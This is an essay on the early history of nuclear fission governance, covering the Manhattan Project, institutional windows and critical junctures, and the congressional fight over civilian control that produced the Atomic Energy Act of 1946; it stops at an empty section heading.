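# Nuclear fission and the institutions built between 1945 and 1957

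## The bomb, the dates and the decisions that could not wait

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two lighter ones. Weight for weight, it releases millions of times more energy than burning coal. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two Japanese cities. Over the next twelve years, governments wrote the first laws and treaties on the subject. They had to settle who would own the uranium and the plants, who would keep the bombs, what scientists could publish, whether companies could build reactors, and how one country could check what another was doing. Some of the institutions they built still operate, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check whether nuclear material has gone missing from peaceful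 use.

### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

When a neutron, one of the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, enters a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits. This splitting, called fission, releases two or three more neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus and continue a chain reaction. The course of the reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another one. The rest escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

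If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, where operators hold *k* at 1 with rods that absorb neutrons. A bomb needs *k* well above 1. If *k* is 2, the number of fissions doubles with each generation of neutrons, and a generation lasts about a hundredth of a microsecond. After eighty doublings, in less than a millionth of a second, nearly a kilogram of uranium has split, roughly the amount that split in the Hiroshima bomb.

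Very few materials can do this. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, meaning atoms of one element that differ in weight. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, and researchers found early on, as the Department of Energy recounts, that uranium-238 could not sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Uranium-235 might, but it makes up less than one per cent of the natural metal, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

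One route to a bomb is therefore to sort the atoms, a process called enrichment. This is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to exploit a weight difference of little more than one per cent. The K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project* lists three methods used in the wartime plants: electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and liquid thermal diffusion.

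The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns within days into plutonium-239, which splits readily. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium without separating isotopes.

Enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. Their legal name in the United States was "fissionable material" under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and became "special nuclear material" under the Act of 1954. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so anyone who wants to prove that no bomb's worth of material is missing has to keep accounts to the kilogram.

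Both routes also lead to electricity, which makes almost every rule about atomic energy hard to write. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Many power reactors run on fuel with about 4 per cent uranium-235, and to reach that level an enrichment plant must remove some 825 of the 993 heavier atoms. To reach 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, it must remove about 992. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way and their effort doesn't track the atom count exactly, but most of the work still goes into reaching reactor grade. A country with a plant that makes reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs to make bomb material, and it may not have to build anything new.

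Plutonium is worse, if anything, because a reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes it whether or not the owner wants any. The wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were built to make plutonium, and their operators released the heat into the Columbia River. A power station uses the heat, but plutonium still builds up in its fuel.

So a legislator or diplomat can't permit the peaceful substance and forbid the military one. The rules have to depend on the degree of enrichment, the quantity, who operates the plant or what the operator intends, and somebody has to be able to inspect the plant. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years around 1946 written with artificial intelligence in mind, says that people at the time rejected a flat ban because it would have given up the benefits along with the bombs. Some American planners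 of 1946 hoped for a technical solution in "denatured" material, which would fuel a power station but be useless in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no such material is technically possible, though people then believed it was.

### The Army's project

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin D. Roosevelt that a single bomb of a new kind might destroy a whole seaport, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. Roosevelt first responded with a little federal money for research. Zaidi and Dafoe date the start of the large effort to October 1941. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up an office called the Manhattan Engineer District to build the plants, and General Leslie Groves took charge of what became known as the Manhattan Project. Britain, which had started first, merged its work into the American project as the junior partner.

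The project was mostly an industrial undertaking. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project*, and more than 80 per cent of the money went on building and running the plants that made fissile material. (The National Park Service counts hundreds of thousands of workers, presumably including everyone who worked on the project at any time.) Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. Companies did much of the building and operating under contract, and the Nuclear Museum lists DuPont, Union Carbide, General Electric, Westinghouse and an arm of Kodak among them. But the Army was in command, and it kept the project largely secret from the public and from most of Congress.

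The first nuclear test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Together the two bombs killed 110,000 to 210,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

### What was open on 15 August 1945

The surrender removed the reason for the project and left its property, staff and secrets where they were. At least five questions had no peacetime answer:

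- Who should own the plants? The Army controlled them, contractors operated many of them, and no law written for peacetime covered any of it.
- Who should hold the bombs and the fissile material inside them? The Army had them too, and Oak Ridge and Hanford were making more.
- What could anyone publish? Journals had printed the basic physics of fission in 1939. The secrets lay in the engineering, and thousands of scientists who knew parts of it were about to go back to their universities.
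- What should the United States tell its allies and the Soviet Union? Britain had put its own experts into the project. The Soviet Union had a bomb programme of its own, and the news from Hiroshima sped it up.
- Could private firms take part? They had built much of the wartime plant, but as hired hands of the government. Nobody had decided whether a company might one day own a reactor, or the fuel in it, or a patent on either.

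These questions were not equally urgent. Nobody could have built a commercial power station in 1945, so the question about private firms could wait, and Congress did not open the field to private reactors until 1954. Decisions about the bombs and the secrets were more pressing because delay would itself affect the outcome. Putting off a decision about the plants left them in the Army's hands, which helps to explain why people who disliked military control were in such a hurry to get a law through Congress. Until the United States decided what to tell the Soviet Union, it would be telling it nothing while Soviet scientists carried on with their own work.

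The Army ran the programme until 1 January 1947, the date FRASER's *United States. Atomic Energy Commission* gives for the transfer to civilian hands, 513 days after Hiroshima. Many of those involved thought the choice could not wait, but the plants did not shut down for lack of a statute.

### Dates, intervals and warheads

Two bodies with similar names appear in the chronology. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the five-member civilian agency that took over the American programme. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) was the forum where governments tried to negotiate international control, which in the 1940s meant placing atomic energy under a world authority with powers over states. In the table, each year's warhead figures appear beside the last event of that year.

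| Date | Event | Days after Hiroshima | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | | | |
| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt | | | |
| August 1942 | The Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | | | |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction | | | |
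| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb | | | |
| 6 August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima | 0 | | |
| 9 August 1945 | Bombing of Nagasaki | 3 | | |
| 15 August 1945 | Japan announces its surrender | 9 | | |
| 3 October 1945 | The May-Johnson Bill, which the military backs, enters Congress | 58 | | |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill for civilian control | 136 | 2 | 0 |
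| 24 January 1946 | The UN General Assembly creates the UNAEC | 171 | | |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC | 312 | | |
| 19 June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet plan | 317 | | |
| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act | 360 | | |
| 30 December 1946 | The UNAEC votes on the American plan | 511 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 January 1947 | The AEC takes over from the Army | 513 | | |
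| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 1,484 | 170 | 1 |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests its first atomic bomb | 2,615 | | |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb | 2,644 | | |
| 8 December 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower gives the "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN | 3,046 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 30 August 1954 | Eisenhower signs a second Atomic Energy Act | 3,311 | | |
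| 23 October 1956 | A conference of 81 nations approves the IAEA's Statute | 4,096 | | |
| 29 July 1957 | The Statute enters into force | 4,375 | 5,543 | 660 |

Truman signed the American law 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima and 224 days after McMahon introduced the bill. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the bill's introduction to 20 December 1945, its passage by the Senate to 1 June 1946 and its passage by the House to 20 July.

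The UNAEC voted 511 days after Hiroshima, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Observers took the abstentions as an effective veto. (Zaidi and Dafoe's narrative places the vote in the Security Council, but it took place in the UNAEC.) The AEC took over the American plants two days later, so the United States settled its domestic arrangements just as the first attempt at an international one stalled.

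The third interval is much longer. Eisenhower proposed an international agency on 8 December 1953, and its Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2016). That is 1,329 days, nearly four times as long as the American Act took. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Act's interval is counted from the bombing of Hiroshima and the agency's from Eisenhower's speech. Counted from Hiroshima, the agency took almost twelve years.

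The American warhead numbers are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), while the Soviet ones are outside estimates. These estimates come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table that an Indian disarmament coalition republished. Norris and Cochran (1997), comparing US and Soviet forces, call the Soviet data "more tentative" because Moscow traditionally released almost nothing about its forces. Reliability still varies by country. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, whose estimates for the Federation of American Scientists run to 2026, describe the American figure as based on "real" numbers and those for several other countries as highly uncertain.

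The Indian table shows roughly how far off an estimate can be. It lists 235 American warheads for 1949, where the official count is 170, and 6,444 for 1957, where the official count is 5,543. Part of the gap may come from what each list counts as a warhead. Still, the figure of 120 Soviet warheads for 1953 is probably not precise enough to rule out, say, 90 or 150. Errors of that size would still leave the United States far ahead, since its lead was about ten to one in 1953 and eight to one in 1957.

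Warhead counts also understate how much the weapons under regulation changed. The nine American weapons of 1946 had a combined yield of 0.18 megatons, or about 20 kilotons each (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons). By 1957, with hydrogen bombs in the stockpile, the total yield was about 17,500 megatons and the average weapon was about 160 times as powerful as in 1946.

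## What an institutional window is, and when this one was open

An institutional window is a short period in which those in power have a wider range of institutional choices than usual. Most of the time, a government can only adjust its institutions, because agencies and laws are already in place and the people who benefit from them defend them. In August 1945 the United States had a nuclear industry but no peacetime law to run it by. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that officials were soon taking seriously proposals far more radical than anything under discussion for other weapons.

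### Critical junctures

Political scientists call an institutional window a critical juncture when the choices people make during it are likely to have long-lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), describe a situation in which the usual economic, cultural, ideological and organisational limits on political action loosen for a relatively short time. Powerful people then have more plausible options, and their decisions matter more for what comes later. The juncture must be short relative to the process it sets off, so a decade could count as a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for an outcome the following year. The chance that somebody's choice will affect the outcome must also be much higher than it was before the juncture or will be after it.

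The second comparison relies on path dependence, which means that an early choice becomes harder to abandon over time. Without it, people could choose again the next year.

An older definition comes from *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's study of eight Latin American countries. It defines a critical juncture as a period of significant change that takes different forms in different countries and is hypothesized to leave different legacies. The junctures in the study lasted between 9 and 23 years. James Mahoney, writing about Central America in 2002, defined critical junctures mainly by choice. Actors adopt one of several available options, and reversing that choice then becomes harder. Capoccia and Kelemen also emphasize choice, but they do not require that anything change.

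They also distinguish a juncture from a crisis. A war or a depression can shake a whole country without changing a particular institution, and another institution may reach a juncture in a calm year. Anyone who calls a period critical therefore has to name the institution it was critical for.

Fast change isn't enough either. Sometimes a cause builds for decades until it passes a threshold, and the institution then changes quickly. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point and don't count it as a juncture, because the outcome had been growing steadily more likely and there was no brief period in which decisions mattered more than usual.

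A near miss, however, counts as a juncture. In a near miss, people could have changed an institution and seriously considered doing so, but left it as it was. Historians who study only the occasions when change came will misjudge what causes it. The atomic talks at the United Nations, which produced no world authority, were a near miss only if agreement was ever plausible; otherwise they were not a juncture. Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards the view that they were not, and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it.

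Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of an outcome, from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards. It counts for more the closer that later level is to certainty. Temporal leverage is the duration of the juncture's impact relative to the duration of the juncture itself. They combine the two in one formula:

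*C* = [(*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁)] × ln(*T*₁ / *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability, *P*₁ the probability afterwards, *T*₀ the length of the juncture and *T*₁ the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from scoring highest merely because they are remote. It is negative when *T*₁ is shorter than *T*₀, and a period with a negative score is not a juncture.

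Suppose one decision, made years before an outcome, raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and another, made hours before, raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The part of the formula in square brackets is about 0.33 for the early decision and about 0.05 for the late one. Capoccia and Kelemen's example of high temporal leverage is January 1933, when the choices of about a dozen people in Germany led to Hitler's appointment as chancellor. One month of manoeuvring preceded a regime that lasted twelve years, a ratio of 144 to 1.

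They offer the formula as an aid to thinking and don't want historians to calculate scores with it. In prose they speak of how long the impact lasts, but *T*₁ runs only until the outcome arrives. For a law that is still in force, somebody has to pick an outcome, such as the law's survival to a given year, before measuring *T*₁. The numbers for the atomic institutions are in the section on endurance.

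Some scholars give choices less weight. In *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, Capoccia describes those who emphasize conditions that existed before the juncture. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for instance, argue that a shock magnifies small existing differences between countries. In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), García-Montoya and Mahoney describe another alternative, the gradual explanation, in which many small, unremarkable causes contribute to the same outcome. Both objections partly apply to 1945. The Army already held the plants, Washington and Moscow already distrusted each other, and the secrecy that Congress later wrote into law had been Army practice for years.

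### One window or three

The twelve years from Hiroshima to the founding of the IAEA could count as one juncture under Collier and Collier's definition, since some of theirs lasted longer. There is a decent case for treating the period this way, because a single event started every argument and the arguments affected one another. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the news of Soviet atomic spies that broke in February 1946 reduced support for both civilian control at home and international control abroad.

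It makes more sense to date a separate window for each institution than to treat the whole period as one. The UNAEC vote on 30 December 1946 and Eisenhower's speech on 8 December 1953 are 2,535 days apart, well over half of the whole period. Capoccia and Kelemen warn that the longer a supposed juncture lasts, the more likely old or new constraints are to take hold again. That happened in those seven years, as the American stockpile grew from 9 warheads to 1,169 and the Soviet Union acquired its own.

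The window for American domestic law is the easiest to date. It opened with the news from Hiroshima and closed 360 days later, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. In between, Congress had two rival bills before it, so there was a real alternative. After the signing, anyone who wanted a different arrangement had to challenge an existing statute and, soon, an existing agency.

International control is a harder case, but the choice seems clearly to have been open in September 1945, given who was arguing for it. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had doubted at the Potsdam conference in July that the United States could safely share atomic secrets with a police state. On 11 September he gave the opposite advice in Stimson (1945), *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, calling the new power too revolutionary "to fit into the old concepts". He wanted to talk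 to Britain and then propose to Moscow an agreement to limit the bomb as an instrument of war. Robert Patterson, who succeeded him that month, declared himself in "thorough agreement" in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. The range of choices had widened, since two successive heads of the War Department were recommending a deal with the main rival.

The UNAEC vote of December 1946 is a generous closing date for the window, even though the American monopoly lasted until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Until that test, the United States could still offer to give up something nobody else had, but a window depends on what people might actually choose. On Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American government had lost whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946, and after that it negotiated for propaganda. By mid-1947 even J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist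 who had led the Los Alamos laboratory and drafted much of the original American proposal, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

The window that opened with Eisenhower's speech and closed when the IAEA's Statute entered into force lasted longest and offered the narrowest choice. Because two large arsenals already existed, a world authority that would own every dangerous plant was no longer a serious option, and governments were choosing among ways to share and inspect civilian technology. Congress reopened American law in the same years and passed a second Atomic Energy Act 265 days after the speech. A strict count by institution could make that a fourth window, for private reactors, but three is more useful for the main story.

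### What a few people prepared

Governments were barely ready when both windows opened in 1945, although physicists had known since 1939 that a fission bomb might be possible. President Roosevelt and Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for him, discussed "after-war control" at some length on 9 October 1941, but nothing followed, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Few officials knew of the project, and those who did were busy trying to make it work.

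The Danish physicist Niels Bohr pushed hardest for telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and starting talks before it was finished. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project on reaching England. He made his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of a memorandum from July 1944, in which he warned that without an agreement in due time, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He was vague about how control would work. By March 1945 he had got as far as proposing a standing committee of experts to follow new techniques and recommend changes to the controls.

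Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, they agreed a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), named after the British code name for the project. In it they recorded that telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, was "not accepted", and they asked for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, but on 22 September he told Bush that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, had come to him worried about the project's future after the war. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that the president had apparently professed not to know what Frankfurter meant. Three days later, in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that Roosevelt had settled post-war atomic relations with Churchill without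 any American advice and had thought the matter "only part way through".

James Conant, who received that complaint, was president of Harvard and Bush's partner in running war research. On 30 September the two men sent Stimson a memorandum of their own. They expected that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. This forecast was close, as the first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. To head off an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, plant or military site in the world. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to alarm at Roosevelt's casual faith in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever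 forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

Bush and Conant couldn't discuss atomic control openly. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Biological Warfare* (2012) describes how they instead worked publicly on rules for germ weapons, privately aiming to try out the kind of regulation they would recommend for the bomb.

In November 1944 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the industrial metallurgist Zay Jeffries, reported on the future of the field. Zaidi and Dafoe place the report among scientists' warnings that an arms race was coming and that there was no "atomic secret" to keep. According to Atomic Archive, another committee, led by Richard Tolman, recommended a peacetime version of Bush's research office.

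On 15 March 1945, Stimson told Roosevelt that there were two ways to control the atomic project after the war. Those already in charge could try to keep it secret and closely held, or there could be international control, with freedom of science and of access. According to his diary entry, printed in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), he said the choice "must be settled before the first projectile is used". Roosevelt agreed, but he died four weeks later.

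Roosevelt's successor, Truman, had accepted the War Department's refusal to tell him what the project was when he was a senator. Stimson and Groves told him on 25 April, 103 days before Hiroshima. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) predicted that smaller nations or even groups might one day build such bombs. He thought that no system of control considered so far would be adequate, and that a workable one would need rights of inspection beyond any yet contemplated. He also announced a committee to recommend what the president and Congress should do once secrecy was "no longer in full effect".

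Stimson formed the Interim Committee in early May. Its eight members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, and none of them then held elected office. They drafted the public statements for the day of the bombing and a bill for domestic control. They reached no firm conclusion about the post-war world. Bush and Conant wanted free exchange of information under international control, while Byrnes wanted the United States to press ahead alone and use its monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The committee tentatively agreed to combine the two approaches.

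In June, Chicago scientists under James Franck argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the trust an international agreement needed, and proposed a demonstration first. Four senior physicists who advised the Interim Committee answered on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They said they were among the few citizens who had been able to give these problems careful thought, but claimed no special competence in the politics.

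The committee advised Truman to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and perhaps to suggest later talks. An Anglo-American committee meanwhile prepared an answer in case Stalin asked for more. According to the record signed by Bundy and Makins, Truman might say he was not ready to take the matter further. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman mentioned a new weapon of unusual force and said nothing more about it.

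### How much of the hurry was secrecy's doing

Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the late start of serious planning largely to secrecy. The dates partly support this. Fermi's reactor demonstrated a chain reaction in December 1942, the bombing of Hiroshima came 978 days later, and the Soviet test came 1,484 days after that. If those 2,462 days were the time available for debate before a second country had the bomb, secrecy prevented debate for about 40 per cent of them. This estimate is crude. Openness during the war might have helped Germany, which was the reason for the secrecy, and might have brought the Soviet test forward.

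Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet government. According to Atomic Archive, the Russians had known of the project since 1942, so for more than two years Soviet intelligence knew more about it than Senator Truman did.

Secrecy also skewed people's sense of how long they had. Groves told officials that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed, but rules separating the parts of the project made it hard for them to argue the point, and Groves could always reply that his critics lacked his information. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves. That belief gave Truman little reason to hurry in the first year.

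Still, secrecy can't explain what the insiders did with the time they had. Roosevelt and Churchill knew everything they needed to and refused Bohr's proposal anyway. Bush and Stimson had a plan and didn't send it on. The Interim Committee had access to the secrets and came out divided. Zaidi and Dafoe add that officials were swamped by the war with Japan, the founding of the United Nations and the rebuilding of Europe. Another obstacle was that nobody could be certain the bomb would work until July 1945. As late as March, Stimson was answering a memorandum suggesting that Bush and Conant might have sold Roosevelt "a lemon". Even without secrecy, Congress would have been slow to design an agency for a weapon that might not work.

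The windows closed for reasons other than secrecy. Congress hurried because delay left the Army in charge, and the UN talks faded as relations with Moscow worsened. The claim that secrecy shortened the time for deciding more than the speed of the technology did therefore explains the late start convincingly, but it explains how soon the windows closed much less well.

The best evidence about the late start is how quickly planning advanced once people could talk openly. In nearly four years of private discussion, from October 1941 to the summer of 1945, the insiders had produced outlines, most of them a few pages long. By November 1945 Bush had a staged plan that ended with converting American bombs to peaceful uses. By March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer and his colleagues had written a detailed design for an international authority that would own the dangerous plants.

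## Civilian control in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

On 19 July 1945, three days after the first atomic test and eighteen days before Hiroshima, four members of the Interim Committee met, with Groves present, to discuss a draft bill for a peacetime atomic commission. Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, a lawyer advising the War Department, had drafted the bill, which put two Army and two Navy officers among the nine commissioners. According to the minutes (Interim Committee, 1945), Bush and Conant wanted only civilians. Royall replied that the field was mainly military, and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. George Harrison, who chaired the meeting, thought a military advisory board would protect the services well enough, provided the president could give them control of the whole field in a war or a threatened emergency. Groves wanted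 some commissioners with military experience but did not insist that they represent the services.

Civilian control means the direction of the atomic programme by officials outside the armed forces. It is separate from custody, the physical possession of the bombs, and from the authority to order their use. Even in this narrow sense, the phrase covered several demands in 1945. Some people wanted to keep serving officers off the commission. Others cared more about who ran the plants from day to day, or whether the president could overrule them. Many scientists mainly wanted to work and publish without being monitored by security officers, a freedom that a civilian commission could deny them as easily as a military one.

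### The War Department's bill and McMahon's

The lawyers' draft became the May-Johnson bill, named after Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado. They introduced it on 3 October, the day Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill, S. 1717, on 20 December. Congress rewrote S. 1717 heavily before passing it, so the table shows it twice.

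| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | S. 1717 as introduced, December 1945 | S. 1717 as signed, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Day-to-day direction | An administrator with wide powers, and a deputy | The commissioners | The commissioners, through a general manager |
| Place for serving officers | Eligible as commissioners, administrator or deputy | None reserved | One post, head of the weapons division |
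| Channel for the armed forces | Officers on the commission | None | A liaison committee with an appeal to the president |
| Fissile material and the plants that make it | Under the commission | Government monopoly | Government monopoly |
| Basic science | Subject to the commission's security rules | Free to publish | Free exchange encouraged, within secrecy rules |

The bills barely differed on ownership. May-Johnson would have given its commission sole custody of raw materials, plants, technical information and patents, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

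The choice between part-time and full-time commissioners affected how much power the administrator would hold. The Interim Committee had favoured paying commissioners by the day, to keep the posts free of political pressure, while the administrator would earn about $15,000 a year. Groves objected to McMahon's full-time commission partly because, according to Atomic Archive, he thought more eminent people would accept part-time work. But nine commissioners who met only occasionally could hardly have run a nationwide industry, so most of the power would have gone to the administrator. Groves seems to have wanted this, since at the July meeting he had asked that the administrator follow general rules and not need the commission's approval for individual decisions. An officer could hold the job, so a single appointment could have put the programme back under military leadership.

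Szilard took another complaint to the House committee in a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. They wrote that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible "to the President or any other authority", and that security rules would let them hide any policy that was open to criticism. This objection would have applied equally to a commission with no military officers. The scientists also resented the penalties for breaking security rules, which Atomic Archive puts at ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, though the museum gives five years. McMahon's first version was less restrictive. *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, quotes a clause under which basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated".

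### Who was on which side

The scientists who supported the May-Johnson bill don't fit well into the familiar story of scientists taking control of atomic energy away from the generals. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, whose Berkeley laboratory had developed electromagnetic separation, all found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Bush and Conant backed it too, although both had asked for an all-civilian commission in July. Bush told the House committee that the state of world affairs "demands a strong United States". He and Conant probably cared more about getting a law soon than about having officers on the commission.

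Most of the project's scientists opposed the bill, but some well-known ones supported it. These supporters had spent the war advising the government and knew the people who would run the new agency. The younger staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge had mostly met the Army as the enforcer of rules about whom they could talk to. Fermi accepted the bill but also warned that the United States would lose its lead in science unless research was free of outside control, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016).

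Still, the familiar account is partly right. The War Department's lawyers wrote the May-Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run the programme, and a military seat on the commission was still in dispute when the two houses met to settle the final text. But the account exaggerates the disagreement. Both camps assumed that a commission would control the materials and the plants, which was remarkable in a country that usually left industry to private firms.

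### Ten months in Congress

The May-Johnson bill stalled in the Senate on its first day. Senators sent most of that day's other bills to committees, but the Congressional Record (1945) lists Johnson's as "ordered to lie on the table". Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican who wanted a joint committee of both houses to take up the subject, had blocked it with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The scientists founded their main lobbying organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, only in November, so they didn't cause this first delay, though they made good use of it.

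In the House, May tried to finish the hearings in one day. On 9 October his committee heard Groves, Bush and the geographer Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, all of whom supported the War Department's position. Szilard, the physicist Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey protested the short hearing and met members of Congress. May then agreed to a second day, 18 October, when Szilard and his Chicago colleague Herbert Anderson testified. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945) is the printed record of both days. The committee then approved a revised bill, and some members added minority views to its report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The full House never voted on the bill.

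The Federation had a small office in Washington and one secretary. Its members had little political experience, but they had built the bomb, and after Hiroshima people wanted to hear from them. Edward Levi, a law professor at Chicago, helped with the legal arguments. Allies formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy, and the campaign won support from the League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the Farm Bureau and a veterans' organisation. Few of these groups had any stake in how physicists published their papers, but they could all object to Congress settling atomic energy policy after one day of testimony.

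McMahon meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. Condon advised the senators, who spent much of November and December learning physics. Truman had dropped the May-Johnson bill by then. John Snyder, who directed the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, had given him an analysis that criticised the bill for neglecting research into peaceful uses.

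Truman explained his new position in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), dated 1 February, four months after his message to Congress. He asked for a full-time commission made up "exclusively of civilians", though he would allow former officers, and he preferred three commissioners to five. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissile material, and thought the disadvantages of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else have the material.

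Two weeks later, the spy news from Canada made senators more receptive to the Army. Groves persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, and on 12 March the Special Committee adopted his amendment by six votes to one, with McMahon opposed. It would have given the board a say in anything the board considered relevant to the common defence and security, which could have meant nearly everything the commission did. The scientists and their allies organised a mass letter-writing campaign in protest, and in early April the committee limited the board to military applications but kept its right to take disputes to the president.

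The Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1946) sent the bill to the full Senate with a 125-page report and a new provision for a joint committee of Congress. Time magazine described the planned commissioners as "five gods of the atomic mountain". The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. The House amended the bill to require a military member on the commission and passed its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79.

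Members of both houses then met in conference to reconcile the texts. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, held out for an all-civilian commission until the House backed down. Within ten months, Vandenberg had blocked the Army's bill, sponsored the Army's amendment and kept the Army off the commission. In another quarrel, over patents, Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for ninety minutes in defence of the Senate's restrictive clause, a detail that Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* takes from Byron Miller, one of the law's drafters. Both houses approved the result on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

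The scientists got most of what they wanted on the commission but much less on secrecy. The law they helped pass no longer promised free publication. Although they had objected to a ten-year sentence in the May-Johnson bill, the new law allowed the death penalty for giving away atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

### How the Act worked

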